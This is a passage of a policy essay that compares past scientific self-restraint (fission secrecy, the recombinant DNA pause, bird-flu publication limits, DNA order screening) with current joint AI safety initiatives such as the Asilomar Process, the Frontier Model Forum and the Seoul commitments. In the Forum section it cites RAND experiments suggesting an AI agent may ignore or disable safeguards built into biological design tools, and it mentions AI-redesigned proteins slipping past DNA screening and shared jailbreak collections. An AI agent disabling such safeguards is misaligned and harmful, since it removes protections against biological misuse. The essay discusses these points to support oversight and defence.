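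This is a good defence of postponing the debate on human genes, but a much weaker one of leaving out weapons. The Soviet Union had signed the convention and sent scientists to Asilomar, one of whom said at the closing session that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community. His government had recently set up Biopreparat, the secret weapons programme, which went on to use genetic engineering. Airlocks and weakened bacteria protect against accidents but do not stop someone who wants to make a more dangerous microbe. Discussing weapons at Asilomar would probably not have changed Soviet policy, but the participants could have stated clearly that their rules did not address deliberate misuse.

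The public did not stay excluded for long. Fredrickson describes about five years of angry hearings, town meetings and lawsuits after the conference. Berg and Singer recall that many scientists lost patience with these debates, but believe the discussion eventually produced public support for the cautious approach.

### Bird flu, 2011 to 2013

In the next case, officials asked scientists to withhold dangerous results that already existed. The H5N1 bird flu virus rarely infects people, but by January 2012 it had killed 340 of the 577 people with laboratory-confirmed infections, according to *Restricted Data on Influenza H5N1 Virus Transmission* (Fouchier, Herfst and Osterhaus, 2012). Health officials wanted to know whether it could start spreading easily from person to person.

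In 2006 an NIH panel made this question a research priority. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* describes how the NIH then commissioned and funded projects by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Tokyo. By 2011 each team had made a modified virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka to *Nature*.

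The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, an independent panel, to review both papers. According to the NIH, the board concluded that the details could help someone who wished to do harm repeat the experiments, and in December 2011 it recommended that the journals leave those details out. The recommendation was not binding, and the board had never made one like it before. SEJ's *US Biosecurity Board Revises Stance on Mutant-Flu Studies* reports that the board also feared full publication would lead more laboratories to take up the work, making an accidental release more likely.

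Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* reports that both journals agreed in principle, provided the government created a way to share the missing details. Health agencies in countries with H5N1 outbreaks, for example, might need to know which mutations to watch for. No such system existed, and it would have had to serve laboratories and officials in many countries.

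Opposition grew quickly. Fouchier's team published a defence of its research in January. In February a World Health Organization meeting of 22 experts recommended publishing the work in full, according to a New York Times report quoted by Emptywheel (2012). At the end of March the US board reconsidered, using revised papers, unpublished data on the spread of the virus and security information. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that the board voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. The government agreed on 20 April, according to Akst's *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Gov’t*, and the journals had printed both papers by the end of June.

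The board's request to withhold details had lasted just over three months. The board reversed its position partly because it had better information. The NIH says that members received new data and clarifications about the experiments. But a third of the members who voted on Fouchier's paper were still opposed. The government had also put itself in an awkward position by asking scientists to hide the results of research it had commissioned.

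On 20 January 2012, the flu researchers voluntarily paused experiments likely to make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals. They wanted time to explain the benefits of the research and to let governments review their safety rules. They planned to wait 60 days but waited a year. Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues ended the pause in *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*, saying that its aims had been met in some countries and nearly met in others. The US government was still working on its rules at that point, and a month later it introduced a special review for funding such experiments.

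This pause held, but it was easier to accept than censorship because Fouchier and Kawaoka kept the credit for their finished work and the researchers themselves decided when to resume. It delayed new experiments by a year but did not affect the two that had caused the alarm.

The US government imposed a longer pause in October 2014, after accidents with dangerous microbes at federal laboratories. It stopped new funding for research expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or transmissible. The pause lasted until December 2017, when officials introduced a new process for reviewing proposals. It was harder to avoid than the voluntary pause because it affected scientists who depended on US grants whether or not they agreed to it. But it did not apply to work that other governments or private funders paid for.

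### DNA orders since 2009

Voluntary screening of DNA orders has lasted far longer than any of these pauses. EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) recounts how a reporter from *The Guardian* bought a short piece of smallpox DNA in 2006 and had it delivered to a London flat. The piece was harmless by itself, but the purchase drew attention to how little some suppliers checked their orders. In November 2009, according to Bionity's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* (2009), five large suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common way to screen orders.

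The consortium's five founders estimated that they had about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. According to GEN, the industry then had 40 to 50 companies, so at least 35 smaller ones shared the remaining 20%. By 2022 the consortium had 23 members, but its share does not seem to have grown. IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* still puts it at roughly 80%, and AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) says only that members have the majority of capacity.

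NTI concludes that about one order in five probably goes unscreened. The figure is rough, because some companies outside the consortium may also screen and market share is not the same as the number of orders. It is also a poor guide to how well the public is protected. A buyer who picks a supplier without thinking about screening has about an 80% chance of choosing a consortium member, but a buyer whom a member turns away can try other companies and needs to find only one that does not screen.

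The consortium has little power over its own members either. EBRC notes that a company had to show when it joined that it could screen, but never had to pass another test. NSCEB's *Gene Synthesis Screening* (2024), from a US commission on biotechnology, adds that no law required a supplier to report a worrying order. Government guidance only suggested refusing it and telling the FBI. The commission also expected screening to do little against sophisticated groups and states, because they could make the DNA themselves.

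Suppliers that check orders are also at a growing disadvantage, because the price of DNA keeps falling while much of the cost of checking stays the same. If a check costs $5, it adds 5% to the cost of a $100 order but 25% to the cost of a $20 order. NTI warns that this strains the voluntary system.

Nobody appears to have published a count of attacks that screening has prevented, and one would be hard to make because a person who expects to be refused may never place an order. But the companies showed that routine screening was practical. The US government's November 2026 policy could require it partly because most large suppliers were already doing it.

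### The 2025 study of screening software

Screening also needs to keep up with new technology. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) found in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* that freely available AI software could redesign hazardous proteins so that screening programs did not reliably recognise the DNA encoding them. They generated more than 75,000 designs, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. They worked entirely on computers, so it is unclear how many of the proteins would have been harmful.

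Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and his colleagues made the discovery in 2023, while preparing an example for a workshop. The Tech (2025) reports that an official who then led biosecurity work at the US National Security Council advised them at the workshop not to distribute their paper. The researchers worked confidentially with DNA suppliers, biosecurity organisations and government officials for ten months to improve the screening programs. They published in *Science* in October 2025, once suppliers had widely adopted the fix. Donlon reports that the updated programs caught 97% of the most dangerous designs.

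The published paper leaves out the most sensitive data and software. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains that scientists can apply for them through IBBIS, a biosecurity nonprofit. Applicants state who they are, where they work and what they want the material for, and a committee of experts reviews each request. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality. IBBIS divides the material into tiers by how dangerous it is, and can release it more widely if the danger passes. The researchers also gave IBBIS an endowment to fund the system.

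*Science* accepted this arrangement, and Microsoft believes it was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access to dangerous information. Something similar might have saved the 2012 compromise over bird flu. But the researchers in 2025 had an easier problem. They had almost two years to design the system, and they had already told the people who most urgently needed the details, a fairly small group of screening experts. The public could also benefit from the fix without seeing how it worked, whereas flu surveillance teams had to know which mutations to look for.

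The system is too new to have faced a serious attempt to get around it. It also withholds only this team's results. The AI software that made them possible is still freely available, so a skilled group could repeat some of the work. Publishing after the fix was still much safer than publishing before it would have been, because anyone who repeats the work now faces better screening.

### Why some restraint held

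The effect of restraint depended heavily on whether one refusal could undo it. Withholding the early fission results required every group that had them to keep quiet, so the refusal in Paris was enough to end the plan. If one laboratory had broken the recombinant DNA moratorium, it would have created its own risk of an accident, but the other laboratories would still have been safer for stopping. DNA screening can likewise reduce the risk from careless buyers even if some suppliers don't take part, but a determined buyer needs only one supplier that doesn't screen, just as one refusal was enough to end the fission plan.

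Restraint also held better when someone controlled something that nearly all the scientists needed. Important American papers went through a few journals whose editors had agreed to help, so Breit did not have to persuade every physicist. The NIH had the same kind of influence through its grants. Szilard had no such influence over the French team, and the DNA consortium has none over companies that never joined.

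The successful requests were also less demanding. The biologists knew in 1974 that a meeting would reconsider their pause within months, and the flu researchers initially promised to pause for only 60 days. Physicists who withheld papers under Breit's scheme could expect to publish eventually and get credit for their work. But Szilard's group offered almost the same terms in 1939, and the French still refused because they did not trust the other physicists to comply. Weart thinks the French might have found a letter from Fermi, Bohr or a leading American more plausible. By June 1940 the war had made many physicists willing to accept terms they had rejected a year earlier.

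Timing also mattered, but acting early was not enough by itself. Szilard proposed secrecy before fission was discovered, when few people took the danger seriously. The biosecurity board reviewed the bird flu papers after the experiments were finished and the authors were ready to publish. The biologists of 1974 acted at a stage between these two, when the technique clearly worked but few researchers had built careers on it.

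How closely scientists complied with a restraint is a poor measure of how much harm it prevented. They complied most fully with the recombinant DNA moratorium, which protected against a danger that turned out to be slight. The secrecy over fission began late and had gaps, but it may have kept a useful result from Nazi Germany. Neither effort stopped the Soviet government from building a nuclear bomb or using the new genetics in its search for biological weapons.

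## How do today's joint initiatives compare with those earlier efforts?

Breit's committee could rely on journal editors to hold back papers, and the NIH could withdraw grants. Most of today's joint initiatives on AI have no comparable power over developers. Their effect depends on who takes part, what they promise, whether anyone checks that they comply, and what happens to a company that breaks its promise.

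### The Asilomar Process

The Asilomar Process began with a conference on 8 and 9 April 2026, at the site in California where the biologists had met in 1975. Anthropic had announced its restrictions on Claude Mythos Preview the day before. More than 100 experts came from AI companies, US national laboratories, foreign ministries, universities and other institutions, according to *CNS Organizes Iconic Asilomar Conference on AI and WMD* (2026), an announcement by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. A graduate of Middlebury, the college that the center is part of, funded the conference. The center's programme, *Silicon, Swords, and Ploughshares* (2026), lists speakers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. One panel discussed what the industry could achieve by regulating itself.

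*The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026), published in June, sets out seven principles. Its authors organised the conference and, as its secretariat, adopted the text themselves on the basis of the discussions. In 1975, by contrast, the participants voted on their organisers' statement. The fact that a company sent an employee to the 2026 conference therefore does not mean it agreed to the principles.

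Most of the principles concern governments at least as much as companies. For example, they require that AI not weaken the barriers against using nuclear and biological weapons, and that humans keep control of any decision to use a nuclear weapon. Others cover inspections that use AI, disinformation, attacks on nuclear and biological facilities, and sharing AI's benefits with all countries.

Under the fourth principle, developers should assess new abilities before release, recognise how those abilities could make it easier to spread or use weapons or change people's incentives to do so, and support stronger oversight as the risks increase. Berke and colleagues add that companies' "legal, financial, and institutional obligations" should reflect the overriding priority of preventing extinction risks.

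Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already assess their models' abilities, so the duty to do so adds little for them. The principle sets no threshold for danger, names no outside assessor and does not require a developer to withhold anything. A company could find that its model helps novices make a pathogen, call for a new law and still publish the weights without clearly breaking the principle. The 1975 statement was much more specific. It matched four levels of risk with precautions and listed experiments that scientists should defer.

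The part about incentives goes beyond what companies do now. Their thresholds for chemical and biological weapons concern how much a model helps someone who already wants a weapon. They do not cover the risk that a model could make a government more likely to start a weapons programme out of fear that a rival will. AI companies are poorly placed to judge that risk, and weapons experts could help them.

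The sentence about financial obligations could also matter a great deal. If the law gave preventing a catastrophe priority over shareholders' returns, directors could withhold a profitable model without worrying that investors would sue. But Berke and colleagues do not propose a specific legal change. They describe the principles as a first statement, open to refinement, and plan a second conference for April 2027.

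### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is a nonprofit that leading AI developers founded in July 2023 and fund. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Meserole (2026), its executive director, told a congressional subcommittee in June 2026 that it had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI and the leading Chinese developers are not members.

Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* sets out the conditions for joining the Forum. A company must be able to build or deploy leading models on a large scale, publicly acknowledge that these models carry serious risks, and publish guidelines for managing those risks. It must also show that its safety reviews could delay or suspend a model's deployment, support outside research, and help fund the Forum for at least three years. Members must therefore have a way to hold a model back, but they don't have to agree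 with each other on when to do so. The Forum does not appear to have published a procedure for checking that members still qualify, or for expelling those that don't.

The members' most concrete promise is an information-sharing agreement that all of them signed in March 2025. According to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it covers three kinds of information:

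- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks
- threats, such as people trying to gain unauthorised access to a model
- worrying abilities, including any that could help someone develop CBRN weapons.

Such sharing can be useful because developers face many of the same attackers. A jailbreak that works on one company's model may also work on another's, and a customer banned by one company may move to a competitor, as the virology platform's operator did with its most sensitive requests. The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology prompts that could have both peaceful and harmful uses.

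The update gives no figures, and the full agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot tell how much the members share or how quickly. Sharing is voluntary, so a member can presumably keep an embarrassing discovery to itself without breaking the agreement. Telling officials is also voluntary. A May brief by the Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes how a developer may choose to inform a government agency about a new ability or early test results.

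Only Forum members receive the information, although other companies may need it more. The Forum plans to try sharing it with other leading developers, but it has good reason to be cautious. A collection of working jailbreaks would help an attacker, and every additional recipient makes a leak more likely.

The Frontier Model Forum also publishes advice on biological risk. Its July 2026 brief, *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, considers what happens when an AI agent operates the specialised design tools that biologists use. The agent could run these tools for people who don't know how, and could help experts make more dangerous designs. Testing the agent or the tool alone might miss both effects. The brief cites RAND experiments suggesting that safeguards inside a biological tool are not enough, because an agent may ignore or disable them. It therefore recommends protections at several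 points, including the AI model, the software that runs the agent, the biological tool and the DNA supplier.

This is useful advice, particularly because Google DeepMind and other members make both kinds of system. But the brief mostly describes what developers could do, and members have not promised to follow it. For example, it suggests that developers "may also consider" giving trusted users early access for defensive work.

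The Forum's nuclear work is harder to judge. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* describes a project to develop shared tests and safeguards against nuclear and radiological threats, including attacks on facilities that process dangerous materials. Specialists review anything the project might publish, because a detailed account of how AI could help an attacker might be dangerous. As with the companies' own tests, this is a good reason to withhold details, but doing so leaves outsiders with little evidence of what the project has achieved.

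In both the Forum and the DNA suppliers' consortium, large companies meet certain standards when they join, and the group has little visible power over them afterwards. But the DNA suppliers agreed on a common way to screen orders, whereas the Forum's members have not adopted a common rule for when a model is too dangerous to release.

### The promises made in Seoul

A larger group of companies made a stronger promise at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included all six current members of the Forum, as well as xAI, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu (now Z.ai). Four more companies joined later.

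Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds. None of the other joint initiatives described here includes such a clear promise of restraint.

Many companies missed the deadline. By April 2025, 12 major developers had published a framework, according to a Forum announcement preserved by Longterm Wiki, so at least eight of the 20 signatories had not. xAI had only a draft when the Paris summit began and did not finish its policy until August. Sixteen months after the deadline, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 without a framework for it. Z.ai has since helped write a framework for open-weight models and delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3, so it seems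 to be moving towards what it promised.

Publishing a framework is also easier than keeping the promise not to deploy an intolerably risky model. It is hard to tell who has kept that promise, because each company sets its own thresholds, judges its own models and can rewrite its framework. Anthropic's current policy no longer commits it to stopping regardless of what rivals do, and OpenAI's lets it lower some requirements after a rival's release. Both policies are hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise, which made no exception for careless competitors.

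No one checks whether developers keep their commitments, and the only penalty for breaking them is criticism. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro months earlier without promptly publishing details of its safety tests. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments. The dispute did not affect the model's availability.

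### What biologists have promised

More than 90 scientists who use AI to design proteins signed their own commitments in March 2024, and others joined later. They signed as individuals, so the commitments do not bind their universities or companies. They promised to avoid research likely to cause overall harm, to evaluate the risks of their AI systems, to report worrying practices, and to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences.

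Nobody inspects the signatories, and one who breaks the promise risks little except colleagues' disapproval. But the promise about DNA is precise, easy to keep and applies when a computer design becomes physical material. The US government's new screening policy will also make it legally binding for signatories with federal life sciences grants. The other promises remain voluntary, and someone who intends harm would not have signed.

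The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI)'s AIxBio Global Forum brings together specialists in AI, biology, security and public policy from several countries. NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* warns that future models could help design entire viruses or bacteria, and that AI agents built for scientific work could make it easier for malicious people to cause harm. The forum has no evident power to discipline developers, so its usefulness depends on whether companies, funders and governments adopt its recommendations.

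### A comparison with the four earlier cases

| | Nuclear fission, 1939–42 | Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Bird flu, 2011–13 | DNA orders since 2009 | AI today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | A few groups of physicists | A small research field | Two teams with finished results, and others in the field | Five founding suppliers, later 23 or more, and others outside | 20 companies in the Seoul commitments, and others outside |
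| Who controls the technology | Physicists, then governments | Scientists, mostly with public money | Scientists with public money | Private suppliers | Private developers, or anyone once weights are public |
| Commercial stakes | Low, apart from hopes for nuclear power | Low at first | Low | Moderate | Very high |
| Ease of copying | Fairly easy for a good physics laboratory | Fairly easy for trained biologists | Hard without a specialised laboratory | Other companies can make the same DNA | Takes months to match a hosted model, minutes to hours to copy published weights |
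| Was a pause agreed? | No, but US journals withheld papers from 1940 | Yes, for seven months | Yes, for a year | No | No joint pause |
| Verification | Review of papers before printing | None during the pause | None during the pause | A test on joining | Companies' own tests, and outside tests mostly by invitation |
| Route into law | US Army took over in 1942 | Conditions on NIH grants | US review of funding | Conditions on US grants from 2026 | California, New York and the EU made parts of companies' policies compulsory |

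The biggest difference from 1975 is who pays for the work. Most of the biologists depended on the NIH, whereas AI developers are rival companies that raise money from customers and investors, so no single funder can discipline them all. Governments could make safety testing a condition of buying a model or of supplying chips, but Chinese companies with domestic customers and chips could avoid much of that pressure.

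Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, modelled on FINRA, a private body that writes and enforces rules for its members in the US financial industry (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). FINRA works largely because US law requires most brokerage firms to join. A firm therefore can't escape the rules by resigning, and one that FINRA expels can no longer do most of its business. A federal agency also supervises FINRA. An AI authority without similar legal backing would have little power over a company that refused to join.

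The second important difference is that no AI initiative has produced a joint pause. The biologists' 1974 request named two types of experiment to stop, but the Asilomar Process has not named any type of model or release that developers should postpone.

Developers could agree to an equally narrow pause, under which they would not publish the weights of any model that gives novices meaningful help with biological weapons until a conference had considered the evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI would lose little revenue by signing, because they earn most of their money from hosted models. Z.ai, Moonshot and other open-weight developers would bear most of the burden, and a refusal by one of them could defeat the purpose, as the refusal in Paris did in 1939. American companies would also need antitrust advice before agreeing.

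AI is easier to supervise than the earlier technologies in one respect. Nobody could inspect every biology laboratory in 1974, but anyone can buy access to a public AI model, or download an open one, and measure how often it refuses dangerous requests. SecureBio has run such tests on 52 models. If developers agreed on a minimum standard for refusals, outsiders could identify a violator within days of a release. It would be much harder for them to check whether a company had tested its model properly before release, which is the main duty in the fourth Asilomar principle.

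### Asilomar and Pugwash as models

Shaw and colleagues invoke the tradition of scientific self-governance from 1975, and say the process also takes inspiration from the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs. The Pugwash movement grew out of a 1955 manifesto against nuclear war whose 11 signatories, most of them leading scientists, included Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell. *The Path to AI Arms Control* places this manifesto among the efforts of scientists horrified by the bombing of Japan. In July 1957, 22 people from ten countries, including Americans, Soviets and a Chinese physicist, met in the Canadian village of Pugwash. Later meetings let scientists from rival countries, many of whom advised their governments, privately discuss technical problems such as how to detect secret nuclear tests. The movement shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

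The 2026 organisers have a fairly weak claim to the 1975 tradition. The biologists in 1975 were restricting their own experiments, and some of their leaders stood to lose from a delay. Most of the 2026 organisers study weapons and have no models to withhold. They also have no moratorium to lift, no vote approving their text and no funder ready to enforce it. However, their main subject is weapons, which the 1975 organisers left off the agenda.

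Pugwash is a closer match. Its members did not control nuclear arsenals either, but they had influence because they understood the subject and could talk to decision-makers. Pugwash was valuable mainly because it brought rivals together, whereas the 2026 programme lists no speaker from a Chinese company or institution, although Chinese companies make many of the strongest open-weight models. The listed experts on China, Russia and South Asia in the session on international perspectives all worked for American organisations. Others may have attended without speaking.

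Shaw and colleagues warn that a process shaped mainly by powerful Western states and their richest companies would lack legitimacy, and they want participants of different generations from around the world. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab will help run the 2027 conference. A UN body may attract Chinese participants more easily than an American college would.

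The Pugwash comparison also weakens the argument for relying on developers because they can act quickly. The first major treaty that historians associate with Pugwash, the partial ban on nuclear tests, came in 1963, six years after the first meeting. The Cuban Missile Crisis and public fear of fallout also contributed to it. If the Asilomar Process works the same way, its main achievement may be better government policy in the 2030s, which would be worthwhile but too late to affect who gets the models of 2027.

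### Can principles be a form of publicity?

Some scholars distrust the whole Asilomar approach. In *Getting democracy wrong*, Blue and Hogan (2024) examine 23 earlier AI principles that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, produced at Asilomar in 2017. They argue that the principles, which thousands of people and organisations signed, shaped public debate in ways that suited wealthy technology companies. In their view, the principles directed attention to distant dangers instead of present harms, left the public out of the discussion, and presented the people who build AI as the natural authorities on how to govern it.

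Blue and Hogan connect this with a wider criticism that companies use ethical principles to avoid scrutiny and regulation. A company can sign a vague statement, benefit from the publicity and change nothing, because nobody can easily accuse it of breaking a promise to be "beneficial". The institute was more specific in March 2023, when it published an open letter asking developers to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. More than 30,000 people signed, but the leading companies did not pause.

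Some of the biologists also came to doubt their own approach. In 2000, many of the original organisers attended a third Asilomar meeting with ethicists, lawyers and officials. According to Blue and Hogan, the participants agreed that the original approach no longer suited biotechnology, partly because commercial interests had given scientists conflicts of interest. Company scientists already dominate work on the most capable AI models, and Berg wrote in 2008 that once they dominate a field, "it will simply be too late" for this kind of self-governance.

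A later meeting showed a different weakness, because its well-chosen principles and wider range of participants did not stop someone who was willing to ignore them. In 2015 Berg helped to organise a discussion of editing human genes, which included ethicists as well as scientists. Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that babies had been born from human embryos he had edited.

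Blue and Hogan wrote before the 2026 principles existed, and their criticism only partly applies to those principles. The new organisers do not sell AI, and they want stronger oversight and treaties. The 2026 principles also cover a much narrower subject than "beneficial AI", and biological misuse is not a distant danger. But most of them are as hard to break as the 2017 principles, and the public had no greater role in writing them.

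The risk of empty publicity also grows as companies sign more declarations. In November 2026, Canada and other countries joined Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral, Cohere and other developers in the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security (Nichols, 2026, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*). In December, several developers agreed to the ten Dumfries House Principles, which followed a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland. *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among the signatories and describes the aim as a "human-centred approach" to AI. Many of these companies had already made a more demanding promise in Seoul, and the next summit might be better used to ask them how they have kept it.

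Voluntary promises can still prepare the way for law, as companies' safety frameworks did in California. This is evidence against the view that self-governance simply replaces regulation. But a weak voluntary standard can also lead to a weak law.

### The case for a standing forum

The organisers' best argument is that AI companies may be the first to notice a new ability, but experts on weapons and conflict have to judge when it creates a real security risk. Herzog and colleagues make this argument and therefore want a standing forum in which developers and outside experts "jointly determine which emerging capabilities warrant closer scrutiny or limits". Anthropic's work with government experts on its nuclear filter showed that neither group can do this well alone.

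Such a forum could also reduce reliance on a handful of experts, which the reviewers of Mythos 5.1 criticised. A standing group could keep a larger list of specialists who had already agreed to confidentiality rules, so that a company could consult them within days. If the group also published its conclusions, outsiders would not have to rely solely on the company's word.

A conference every April is too infrequent to do that. Anthropic released Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 within eight months of the first conference. The forum would need permanent staff, secure access to unreleased models and enough experts to review several companies' models at once. Some of the work would require security clearances, which would make it harder to include the wide range of countries that Shaw and colleagues want.

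Other organisations already do parts of this work. UNIDIR (2026) describes its new Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security as a permanent global platform, though the centre covers much more than weapons of mass destruction. The Frontier Model Forum consults outside experts but belongs to the industry. Government institutes test unreleased models and have access to classified knowledge that a private forum would struggle to get. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking developers to submit advanced models for voluntary review, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). None of them offers a place where companies and independent weapons experts decide together, before a release, whether an ability needs limits.

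That would require companies to give up some control over their own products, and it is unclear whether any has agreed to. Shaw and colleagues write that several leading AI companies and multiple states have endorsed the need for an ongoing process, but do not name them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind sent speakers to the first conference, but that does not show that they endorse its principles. Shaw and colleagues also acknowledge that many AI companies and investors do not yet see nuclear and biological restraint as their responsibility.
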